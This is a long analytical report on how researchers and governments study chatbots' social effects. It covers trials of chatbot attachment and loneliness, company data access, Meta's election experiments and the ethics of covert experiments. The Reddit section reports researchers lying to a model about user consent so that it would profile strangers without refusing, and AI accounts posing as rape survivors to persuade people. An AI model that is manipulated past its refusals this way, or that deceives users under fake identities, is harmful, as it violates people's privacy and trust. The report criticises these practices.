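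Distress at losing a chatbot does occur outside paid studies. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. Those people had chosen a companion for themselves, so their reactions are better evidence of how strong an attachment can become, though they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

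### No gain in emotional or social health

Friendlier chatbots improved people's mood slightly, by 2.9 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They did not detectably improve emotional or social health. Before and after the trial, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Friendliness changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13).

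These results are more informative than the claim about dependency, because the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm to the average person. A company that says its chatbot's warmth makes users less lonely would need to explain why no such effect appeared in this trial after a month.

People who discussed their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm or only less good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations better in the policy group and no different in the personal group, so the researchers suggest that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being harmed.

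That comparison is weak because nobody randomly assigned people to one session or a month of sessions. People who sign up for a daily commitment may have more free time, steadier lives or more interest in chatbots than people who sign up for half an hour. Debating British policy with a chatbot also seems unlikely to improve anyone's emotional health. A daily routine, the money or some difference between the two groups seems at least as likely an explanation. The comparison of farewell rates, 44% against 28%, has the same weakness, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge.

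### What the trial could not test

The random assignment shows that friendly chatbots did people no more good than cold ones. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that a month of extensive AI use brought no discernible benefit, but the trial had no group that went without AI. Their conclusion depends on a comparison with people who used the chatbot for a single session. To test it, researchers would recruit everyone on the same terms and randomly assign some of them to spend ten minutes a day writing a diary or talking to another person instead.

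"Extensive" also overstates how much people used the chatbot. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes in a month, and some people spend that long with a companion app in an evening. The researchers suspect that the main danger of heavy use is that it takes time away from sleep, exercise and friends, but ten minutes a day takes away very little.

Participants also had little say over how much they used the chatbot. They could miss only one session a week, and because they were paid to return, they had no reason to consider whether they wanted to. Keeping usage constant makes the arms comparable, but it removes the most natural sign of dependence, which is how often people return when nobody is paying them. Free access for a few weeks after the last paid session would have let the researchers count conversations in each arm instead of asking people how likely they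 were to seek companionship from AI.

Kirk and colleagues describe their model as several orders of magnitude smaller than the best available in 2025, and the chatbots on sale at the end of 2026 are far more capable than those 2025 models. Better models might make a friendly manner more convincing, so the level of friendliness that puts people off could change or disappear. The broad pattern of early appeal and later boredom may be more likely to hold with newer models, but only a new trial can establish that.

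Participants were adults recruited through Prolific, with quotas to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 4%, or about 80 people, did so daily, which left about 16 at each of the five levels of friendliness. Heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who rarely used it, but the researchers found no group in which the companionship conditions had a reliably larger effect. They could easily have missed one, because the groups that worry governments most contained so few people.

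The trial provides even less evidence about people in crisis. If one in 200 participants had been badly affected, that would have been about ten people, too few to noticeably change the average. Children, the focus of much public concern, did not take part.

Oxford researchers have since planned a longer trial. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, they aimed to follow people for several months during 2026 and measure whether using AI changes what they expect of other people and how willing they are to help or harm them. If chatbots do damage relationships, these measures might show it before a loneliness score does.

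### Safeguards and retention

Testing whether people become attached to a chatbot means risking that they will. AISI's internal research review and an Oxford ethics committee both approved the trial, and participants gave informed consent. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only to report technical faults.

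At the end of each week, the researchers directed people who had discussed their personal lives to NHS health information, and people who had discussed policy to balanced news coverage. After the last session, they explained the purpose of the trial, the psychology of relationships with machines and the range of opinion on whether AI could be conscious, and suggested further reading. The discussion of consciousness was relevant because a month with a friendlier chatbot had raised people's ratings of how likely AI was to be truly conscious by 4.9 points.

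The button is a sensible protection against disturbing replies, but it works less well against gradual attachment, which a person may find pleasant. The weekly survey was better suited to detecting that. In a future trial, staff could contact participants whose separation distress reaches a set level or whose well-being falls by a set amount. They could also check on participants a few months later, because people finished this trial with a somewhat greater desire for AI companionship, and the published results do not show how long that lasted.

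Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, and 1,820 of those (91%) reached the final survey. Nearly four in five completed every session. Dropout did not differ detectably between arms, so it probably did little to distort the comparisons. In the single-session trial, 86.5% returned for the follow-up a month later, which suggests that frequent contact keeps people in a trial better than a long gap does. The chatbot may also have helped, since one of the weekly tasks was to discuss with it whether to continue in the study.

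### What a long trial costs

If Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, the lowest rate in AISI's advice trial, each person would have earned £60 for five hours' participation. This assumes 16 ordinary weekday sessions of 10 minutes, including questions, four Friday sessions of 25 minutes, and first and last surveys of 20 minutes each. Pay for all 2,028 people would come to about £120,000. The single-session trial and the calibration study would add under £20,000, bringing the estimate to roughly £140,000 before bonuses, platform fees, computing and salaries.

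The estimated £60 per person is 20 times the £3 assumed for a persuasion trial. Even so, by this estimate the whole study cost less in participant pay than the persuasion trial with 76,977 participants, and about 0.2% of AISI's annual funding. A repeat with 3,000 people on each side would cost around £360,000. Cost becomes a serious obstacle only in studying rare harms. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-1,000 risk would require 47,000 people, who would cost about £2.8 million to follow for a single month, and studying a crisis that takes a year to develop would mean paying for twelve months.

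## Access through the company: OpenAI with MIT, and Meta's election studies

AISI could steer an open-weight model without anyone's permission. But the heaviest users of chatbots are customers of companies such as OpenAI, and only those companies know who they are. Researchers who want to study these people, or to change the chatbot they use every day, need the company's agreement, which gives the company some influence over the research.

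### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, adults in the United States used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

OpenAI gave each participant a ChatGPT account preset to use text only, a neutral and professional voice, or a warmer and more expressive voice. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal subjects (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal subjects (such as how historical events shaped technology) or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use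 that causes trouble in the rest of a person's life.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the version of the chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the warmer voice. Adjusting for time therefore means comparing average users of the warmer voice with people who typed for unusually long, which loses much of the benefit of random assignment. A later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of either the type of chatbot or the topic.

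About 327 people used each type of chatbot. By the earlier power formula, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between first and last scores, comparing two groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the trial's four-point loneliness scale. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a large difference between voice and text, but it could easily have missed a small one. It also doesn't contradict AISI's finding that friendlier chatbots increased separation distress. OpenAI used written instructions to make its voice warmer, and in AISI's tests such instructions changed GPT-4o's friendliness much less than steering changed Llama's.

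Attrition is a bigger worry. More than 60% of the 2,539 people the researchers enrolled are missing from the results, whereas 91% of the people who started AISI's month-long trial reached the final survey. Some of the missing people left, and the researchers excluded others for skipping three days in a row, sending too few messages or not keeping to their assigned version. In practice, only the voice groups could break the last rule, because they could still type, while OpenAI had switched off voice for the text group. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which suggests that each lost about the same number of people, but they may have lost different kinds of people.

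### Why heavy use may not be the cause

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version of the paper, an extra standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.05 points less social contact on a scale from 0 to 5. These differences are small, and heavier use may not have caused them, because people weren't randomly assigned to use the chatbot more or less.

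If a participant's partner moves out in the second week, the break-up could lead the participant both to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to finish the month lonelier. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't remove the effect of a break-up that happened later. The adjustment works even less well for emotional dependence, which the researchers first measured after a week of use, when the chatbot might already have had an effect.

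People who had less social contact at the start used the chatbot slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, so initial contact explains less than 1% of the variation in use. The correlation between use and the change in social contact over the month was stronger, at −0.22. Having less contact at the start therefore probably doesn't fully explain this second correlation, and the rest could reflect events during the month, an effect of the chatbot, or both.

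Fang told a reporter that the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. OpenAI could test whether more use does harm by randomly limiting some accounts to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. The researchers could also add a group that used no chatbot. The study had no such group, so they couldn't tell whether the slight average fall in loneliness over the month came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the season.

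Even that trial would need heavier users to answer the question that worries governments. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI could find much heavier users in its own records. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), picked out the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode each day and kept following them. It compared this growing group with randomly chosen users of the same feature.

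An AI model checked each conversation for signs of emotional involvement, such as loneliness, affection or pet names. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the model's yes-or-no answers. The model made about 36 million checks on a little over 3 million conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, mentions "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure seems to count checks rather than conversations, which makes the study sound more than ten times as large as it was.

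Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users the researchers analysed in detail rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional involvement. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people, and a trial that recruits from the general public will contain very few of them, as AISI's month-long trial did.

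The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. OpenAI could match each reply to the person's account, whereas an outside researcher would normally have only the survey answers. People who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional involvement in their conversations, although only about 400 people had both answered the survey and had enough conversations in English to compare.

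Usage records can still mislead. Among ChatGPT's ordinary users, most signs of emotional involvement appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the OpenAI and MIT trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users were more emotionally involved. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A regulator with only the usage records might have concluded that voice makes people emotional.

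The records also didn't show why a small group of heavy users became more emotionally involved over time. The chatbot might have encouraged them, or something might have happened in their lives. OpenAI didn't know basic facts such as users' gender or previous experience with AI. Outsiders can reuse the researchers' public instructions to the AI model, but they can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations, so they have to trust OpenAI's figures.

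A better study would combine the records with the trial. OpenAI could invite thousands of its heaviest users, tell them what the research is about, and randomly assign those who agree to different versions of the chatbot. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Heavy users who opt in may differ from those who don't, but they would represent heavy users far better than the trial's paid volunteers, nearly 70% of whom had never used voice mode.

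### Meta and "independence by permission"

Meta, then called Facebook, allowed experiments of this kind during the 2020 US presidential election. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose 15 others to work with the company's researchers. With users' consent, the team changed what some people saw on Facebook and Instagram. For example, one group saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by the company's algorithm, and another saw no reshared posts. A third group stopped using their accounts for a while.

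Outside researchers could not have run Meta's election studies alone. *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (UT Austin, 2023) reports that the chronological feed considerably changed what people saw, showing them more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil content. Neither the chronological feed nor removing reshared posts reduced political polarisation.

When it announced the project, Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions or conclusions. The academics asked Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but a poor model for future research, because the academics had "independence by permission".

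Wagner explained the phrase in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics controlled the studies' design, methods and interpretation. Meta paid for the work and kept the data on individual users. Its staff ran analyses while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. Meta could also refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds. It rejected the idea of testing new features that might reduce polarisation, so the academics could study the effects of switching off existing parts of Facebook but not of adding new ones.

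The outside researchers also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who followed whom and came away thinking it couldn't have them. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used such data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. A government would have the same difficulty with an AI company unless it employed people who knew what records such companies keep.

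Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. They had an innocent reason too, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little harm, and Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, used the results to argue that there was little evidence Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they were the only cause.

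The academics in Meta's election studies can fairly be called independent in their conclusions, but not in their choice of questions or their access to the data. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as having had full operational and intellectual independence. Wagner's account is more convincing because it separates the three.

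The work was also slow. It began in spring 2020, the first four papers appeared in July 2023, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published another in May 2025. If a chatbot trial took three years to publish, hardly anyone would still be using the models it tested.

### A news feed that changed during the experiment

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared people who saw posts in chronological order with a control group that kept the usual algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the control group, so the algorithm appeared to reduce people's exposure to misinformation.

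But Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these changes had altered the control condition during the experiment, and that the original article hadn't reported this. Using another set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

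For a rough estimate of the effect, the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content can be set at 100, which makes the algorithm's share 59. If the emergency changes cut the algorithm's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 78 without them (59 / 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. If they took effect only on election day, 3 November, they covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the gap without them would have been about 32%. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did, but the difference was smaller than the article suggested.

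The calculation assumes that Meta's changes caused the entire 24% fall. Bagchi and colleagues are cautious about this assumption because they measured untrustworthiness differently and the two periods didn't match exactly. The changes' true effect could also have been larger, because a surge in false stories after the election may have hidden part of it.

Guess and colleagues had reasonably warned in the original article that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not tell from this warning that the control group's algorithm had itself changed. The change also limits what can be concluded from the finding on polarisation. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, so it is weaker evidence of what Facebook's feed does in an ordinary month.

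The academics had publicly recorded their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to record changes to its product. AI companies also update chatbots often, and a new version can be noticeably more persuasive than the last, as happened with GPT-4o. If a company made such a change halfway through a trial, researchers might have no way of knowing. A government should ask the company either to keep the model fixed throughout the trial or to supply a dated list of every change. Munger goes further in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that platforms change too fast for academics to repeat such studies, so regulators should compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects.

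### Which questions each kind of access can answer

AISI has run most of its trials without this sort of partnership. What it can learn depends on which parts of a system it can reach:

| Access | What researchers can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether a released chatbot changes what volunteers think or do | AISI's trial of personal advice from GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model further | Whether a paying customer could make a commercial model more persuasive | The version of GPT-4o that AISI and its partners trained to pick persuasive replies |
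| Open weights | What one trait does to users at different strengths | AISI's friendlier and colder versions of Llama |
| Unreleased model | Whether a new model affects people more strongly than the current one, before it goes on sale | A persuasion trial like AISI's, run before release |
| Usage records | How many people use a chatbot heavily, what for, and how this changes over time | OpenAI's study of heavy voice users; AISI had to ask people in a survey |
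| Random assignment of live users | What a change to a product does to people who already use it for their own reasons | Meta's feed experiments |

Open weights give researchers the most control, and no company can alter the model during a study. But participants still know they are in a study and talk to a chatbot they didn't choose. Usage records cover real behaviour but have no control group. Only random assignment of live users allows a fair comparison during everyday use, but it requires the most cooperation from the company.

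Researchers have found partial substitutes that don't need a company's permission, such as the chat histories that survey workers donated to Guntuku's study and the chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built. But a new service starts without the years of habit and stored memories that tie people to the chatbot they already use.

### What AISI's agreements with companies cover

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) agreements with AI companies are voluntary and mostly concern security. Its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and helping to strengthen the safeguards. AISI's experts need to attack the models to do this, and records of ordinary customers' conversations would be of little use.

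An agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 is broader. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. It lists AI's effect on economic activity and the monitoring of models' written reasoning among the first subjects. Google DeepMind (2025) says it will share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas".

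"Data" could mean test results, training material or what people type into Gemini, the company's chatbot. The word is too vague to count as a promise to share users' conversations, and sharing data also wouldn't let AISI change the chatbot for a random half of Gemini's users. For trials of social effects, AISI would need an agreement that specifies which records it can see, who may analyse them and how users give consent. The agreement would also need to settle in advance who can stop a study and who decides when to publish. Those were the points on which the academics who worked with Meta were weakest or had to fight hardest.

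A company has some reason to agree to a study, because people are more likely to believe good news about its product from a government body. But it can also refuse the studies it expects to go badly. If it does so quietly, the published results will be too favourable overall, even though each one is honest. AISI could partly guard against this by publishing a list of the studies it proposed and the company's answers.

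### Companies testing manipulation themselves

AI companies also run trials on their own. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation is probably the largest such trial of 2026 with public details. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested one AI model with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. If the participants were evenly spread, there were about 1,100 for each combination of country and subject.

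The researchers found that a model's success at manipulation in one subject did not predict its success in another, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Proved AI Can Manipulate You. Now What?* (2026). This matters for AISI because its largest trials have been about politics. A chatbot that barely shifts views on housing policy might still persuade people to make a bad investment, so a government would have to test for that separately.

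Google DeepMind can act on test results before it releases a model, which gives it a clear advantage over an outside body. Google DeepMind (2026) says it uses these tests as the basis for checking models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. AISI can only recommend changes to a company's safety framework, but Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for manipulation to its own. The framework sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra precautions.

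The study's weakness is that all twelve authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind, and Google sells the model. According to Intelligibberish, outside academics chaired the internal board that reviewed the study. Such a board can protect participants, but that is different from having an outsider choose the questions or decide whether to publish embarrassing results. The company's decision to release its methods and materials is probably the more useful safeguard. AISI could use them to repeat part of the study on the public version of Gemini without special access.

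## A covert experiment on Reddit and the rules of ethics review

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment, unlike the people whose feeds Meta changed in its 2020 election studies, who had agreed to take part. The researchers used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose mind changes can award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it.

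The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI text. The researchers still posted 1,783 AI-written comments, which earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The comments appeared in more than 1,000 discussions, according to Synopsis, a University of Lausanne publication, and came from dozens of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

Some of these people had detailed life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A second AI model read people's old posts and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. The researchers falsely told this model in its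 instructions that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed. Presumably the researchers wanted to stop the model from refusing to profile strangers.

Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, in the researchers' draft, personalised comments succeeded 18% of the time and AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The comparison with humans is weak because human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The AI comments also used invented biographies, so if someone changed their mind about sexual violence after reading a supposed survivor's account, nobody can tell whether the argument or the false experience persuaded them. The experiment may show how persuasive a dishonest bot can be on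 a forum, but a government could learn little from it about how persuasive an honest chatbot would be.

### What the ethics committee had advised

The researchers had submitted their plan to the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the application covered four studies, and this was the only one that involved AI bots. The university told Ho (2025) that the project's stated subject was whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate.

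The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all of the platform's rules. They broke the rules anyway and told nobody on the forum about the study until they had finished. The committee could not have stopped them, because its recommendations are not legally binding. Yet when the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, they said the university's review board had approved the study, and they gave an approval number.

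The researchers also changed the experiment after the ethics review. According to the moderators' account, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers cited a provision that lets them submit a group of studies before settling the details of each one.

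The university gave a confusing account of its responsibility. The committee's chair told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich researchers or students took part while it was running. If so, the team relied for four months on approval from a university where none of them worked. A government that uses outside committees could avoid this by making approval binding and requiring a new review whenever the design or the responsible institution changes.

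### How the paper was withdrawn

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and advise against publication. The university replied that it had no power to block the paper. It added that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment.

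The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Reading a comment in advance can catch abuse or dangerous advice, but it doesn't protect a rape survivor who confides in a stranger who claims a similar history and later learns that the stranger was a machine.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst ethical violations she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and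 the researchers.

Within days the researchers apologised and abandoned the paper. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also promised never to use the data again. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The deception therefore produced only an anonymous draft, which other researchers cannot check against the data.

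The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. This method avoids deceiving anyone, but researchers cannot use it to learn whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, also condemned the Zurich experiment but defended field experiments in general.

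### How Facebook's experiment escaped review

Facebook had caused a similar row in 2014 over an experiment on 689,003 people. For one week in January 2012, it had shown some users fewer positive posts in their news feeds and others fewer negative posts, to see whether emotions spread between friends. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts went on to use slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, and people who saw fewer positive posts did the opposite.

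The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. By the power formula given earlier, a trial would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect an effect that small, or half that many if first measurements correlated 0.7 with later ones. Facebook could easily include that many people because it didn't ask them to take part. Its only claim to their consent was that they had accepted the site's terms of service.

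American rules on research did not prevent this. The main one, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. Facebook was a private company running an experiment for its own purposes. According to Schroeder (2016), researchers from Cornell and the University of California, San Francisco, joined Facebook's data scientists for the analysis after the company had changed the feeds and gathered the data. Cornell's review board was therefore involved too late to protect anyone in the experiment. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told *The Atlantic*, in remarks that Retraction Watch reproduced, that the researchers had reported the board's approval for a "pre-existing dataset".

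The journal, PNAS, did not retract the paper but published a statement of concern. In it Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's practices might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. Facebook and the lead author apologised. According to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), the strength of the reaction surprised the company, the journal and the researchers.

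An AI company could use the same route today. It could make its chatbot more flattering for a random half of its customers, record the results, and offer them to academics or a government as existing data. Officials who accept such an offer should at least ask what the customers knew. If the officials help choose the research question, they should have the plan reviewed before the company changes anything, because they are then helping to design the study as well as using its data.

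### The case for covert trials

People may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. Someone who expects a chatbot to argue may become more guarded, or may report a change of opinion to be helpful. Paid participants also give the chatbot more attention than they would at home. A covert field trial removes these distortions, and it would reproduce what a government worried about covert influence wants to measure.

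*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) tested whether people respond differently when they believe they are talking to an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Labelling a chatbot as an AI may therefore increase its influence, and a trial with undisclosed bots could underestimate how persuasive disclosed ones can be.

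Tomaino's study is also an argument against the Zurich method, because it measured the effect of a false belief among study participants rather than in a forum where people had gone for a real conversation.

Some researchers defended Facebook on different grounds. In a 2014 *Nature* article cited in Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm*, Michelle Meyer and colleagues noted that companies constantly test changes on their customers. They warned that if only the companies that publish face a scandal, the others will learn to keep quiet. The worry is reasonable, but it is a better argument for requiring companies to disclose their experiments than for letting researchers run secret ones.

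### Consent, distress and trust in government

People who don't know they are in a trial can't refuse or leave. They also can't use safeguards such as the "Report Harm" button in AISI's four-week trial. On a public forum, researchers don't know who has been exposed, because many people read discussions without posting.

Researchers who experiment covertly also can't keep out the people most at risk. Reddit accepts users from the age of 13, and researchers can't tell from an account name whether its owner is a child or is suicidal. The Zurich team could guess users' ages from their posts, but secretly profiling people to protect them would be another violation of their privacy. The canton of Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling, though she had not yet opened a formal investigation.

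A covert experiment is riskier for a public body than for a university. If AISI secretly argued with citizens about immigration or taxes, it would be doing what governments accuse hostile states of doing, whatever its reasons. People who found out would have grounds to suspect other government accounts, and might refuse to join later trials. AISI's largest studies need tens of thousands of volunteers, so if it lost their trust, it could lose more evidence than it gained from the covert trial.

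Low-risk covert studies may still be justified. A tax office, for example, can send two versions of a reminder letter and count the replies to learn which wording works, without inventing a person or drawing anyone into a private conversation. Covert studies of political persuasion and emotional attachment are much harder to justify.

### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Researchers can keep some of the realism by telling people they are joining a study but not exactly what it tests. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, two Irish psychologists whom Swissinfo cites, describe telling participants in misinformation studies that the research is about news consumption in general. Participants still consent to taking part and to the use of their data, and they learn the full purpose afterwards.

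Velez and colleagues took this approach in their eight-week covert trial, using the consent form to warn participants about persuasive information. A monitoring system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations. The trial is good evidence that researchers can get consent and still test hidden persuasion over weeks of fairly ordinary use.

Everyone received the warning, so its effect on the result is unknown. A future trial could measure this by randomly assigning people to different consent forms. One form might say that researchers will vary how the chatbot behaves, and another that the chatbot may try to change participants' political views. If both groups changed their views by about the same amount, researchers would have less reason to worry that informed consent distorts the results.

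Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study's real purpose afterwards, does not always undo persuasion. Participants in AISI's largest persuasion trial learned at the end of the session that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, yet more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. All participants were debriefed, so the trial cannot show how much debriefing helped.

A better debriefing would correct the false claims each participant had read and give the strongest case for the other side. Researchers could then measure opinions once more before people leave. Anyone still upset should be able to reach a member of staff, and people who object to the deception should be able to withdraw their data. Velez and colleagues' published ethics statement doesn't mention a debriefing. The omission matters less than it would in a trial with large effects, but people should still be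 told if they have been argued with in secret.

### The rules a government team meets

In Britain, no single law requires an ethics committee to approve every study of people. Civil servants follow guidance from Government Social Research, a profession that includes many of the government's researchers. Under this guidance, a study should have a clear public benefit, sound methods, informed consent and protection against harm. Departments apply the guidance themselves. Usually the research team assesses the risks and refers difficult cases to more senior or specialist reviewers.

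University partners have their own ethics committees. British universities generally require staff to get approval before starting research on people, and funders and journals expect it too. A university can discipline a researcher who ignores a committee's binding decision, but it can't discipline a civil servant working on the same project. Studies that recruit patients through the NHS normally need approval from a separate NHS research ethics committee.

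Data protection law applies whether or not an ethics committee reviews a study. It gives extra protection to information about health, ethnicity and political opinions, which chatbot trials often collect. In that respect, a regulator can have more power over a study like Zurich's than the committee that reviewed it.

In the United States, institutional review boards usually conduct ethics review. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. A board can therefore approve a covert experiment, but to approve the Reddit one it would have to accept that false accounts of rape and secret profiling met those conditions.

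The rule also exempts some studies from full review, among them "benign behavioural interventions", such as puzzles or online games. Adults must agree to take part beforehand. Researchers may mislead them only if they have agreed to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it, which puts the middle course into law. There are further conditions to protect privacy. A short persuasion trial could meet the main tests fairly easily, while a month-long trial of dependence would struggle:

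| Condition for the exemption | Nine-minute political conversation | Month of conversations to test dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Adults agree beforehand | Yes | Yes |
| The intervention is brief | Yes | Doubtful, with 20 sessions over four weeks |
| It is harmless and painless | Probably | Unknown, since the trial is meant to find out |
| Lasting serious harm is unlikely | Yes, for most subjects | Hard to promise if researchers suspect dependence |
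| People are unlikely to find it offensive or embarrassing | Depends on the subject | Less certain when they discuss their private lives |
| Data come from people's answers or recordings | Yes | Yes, but company usage records might not qualify |

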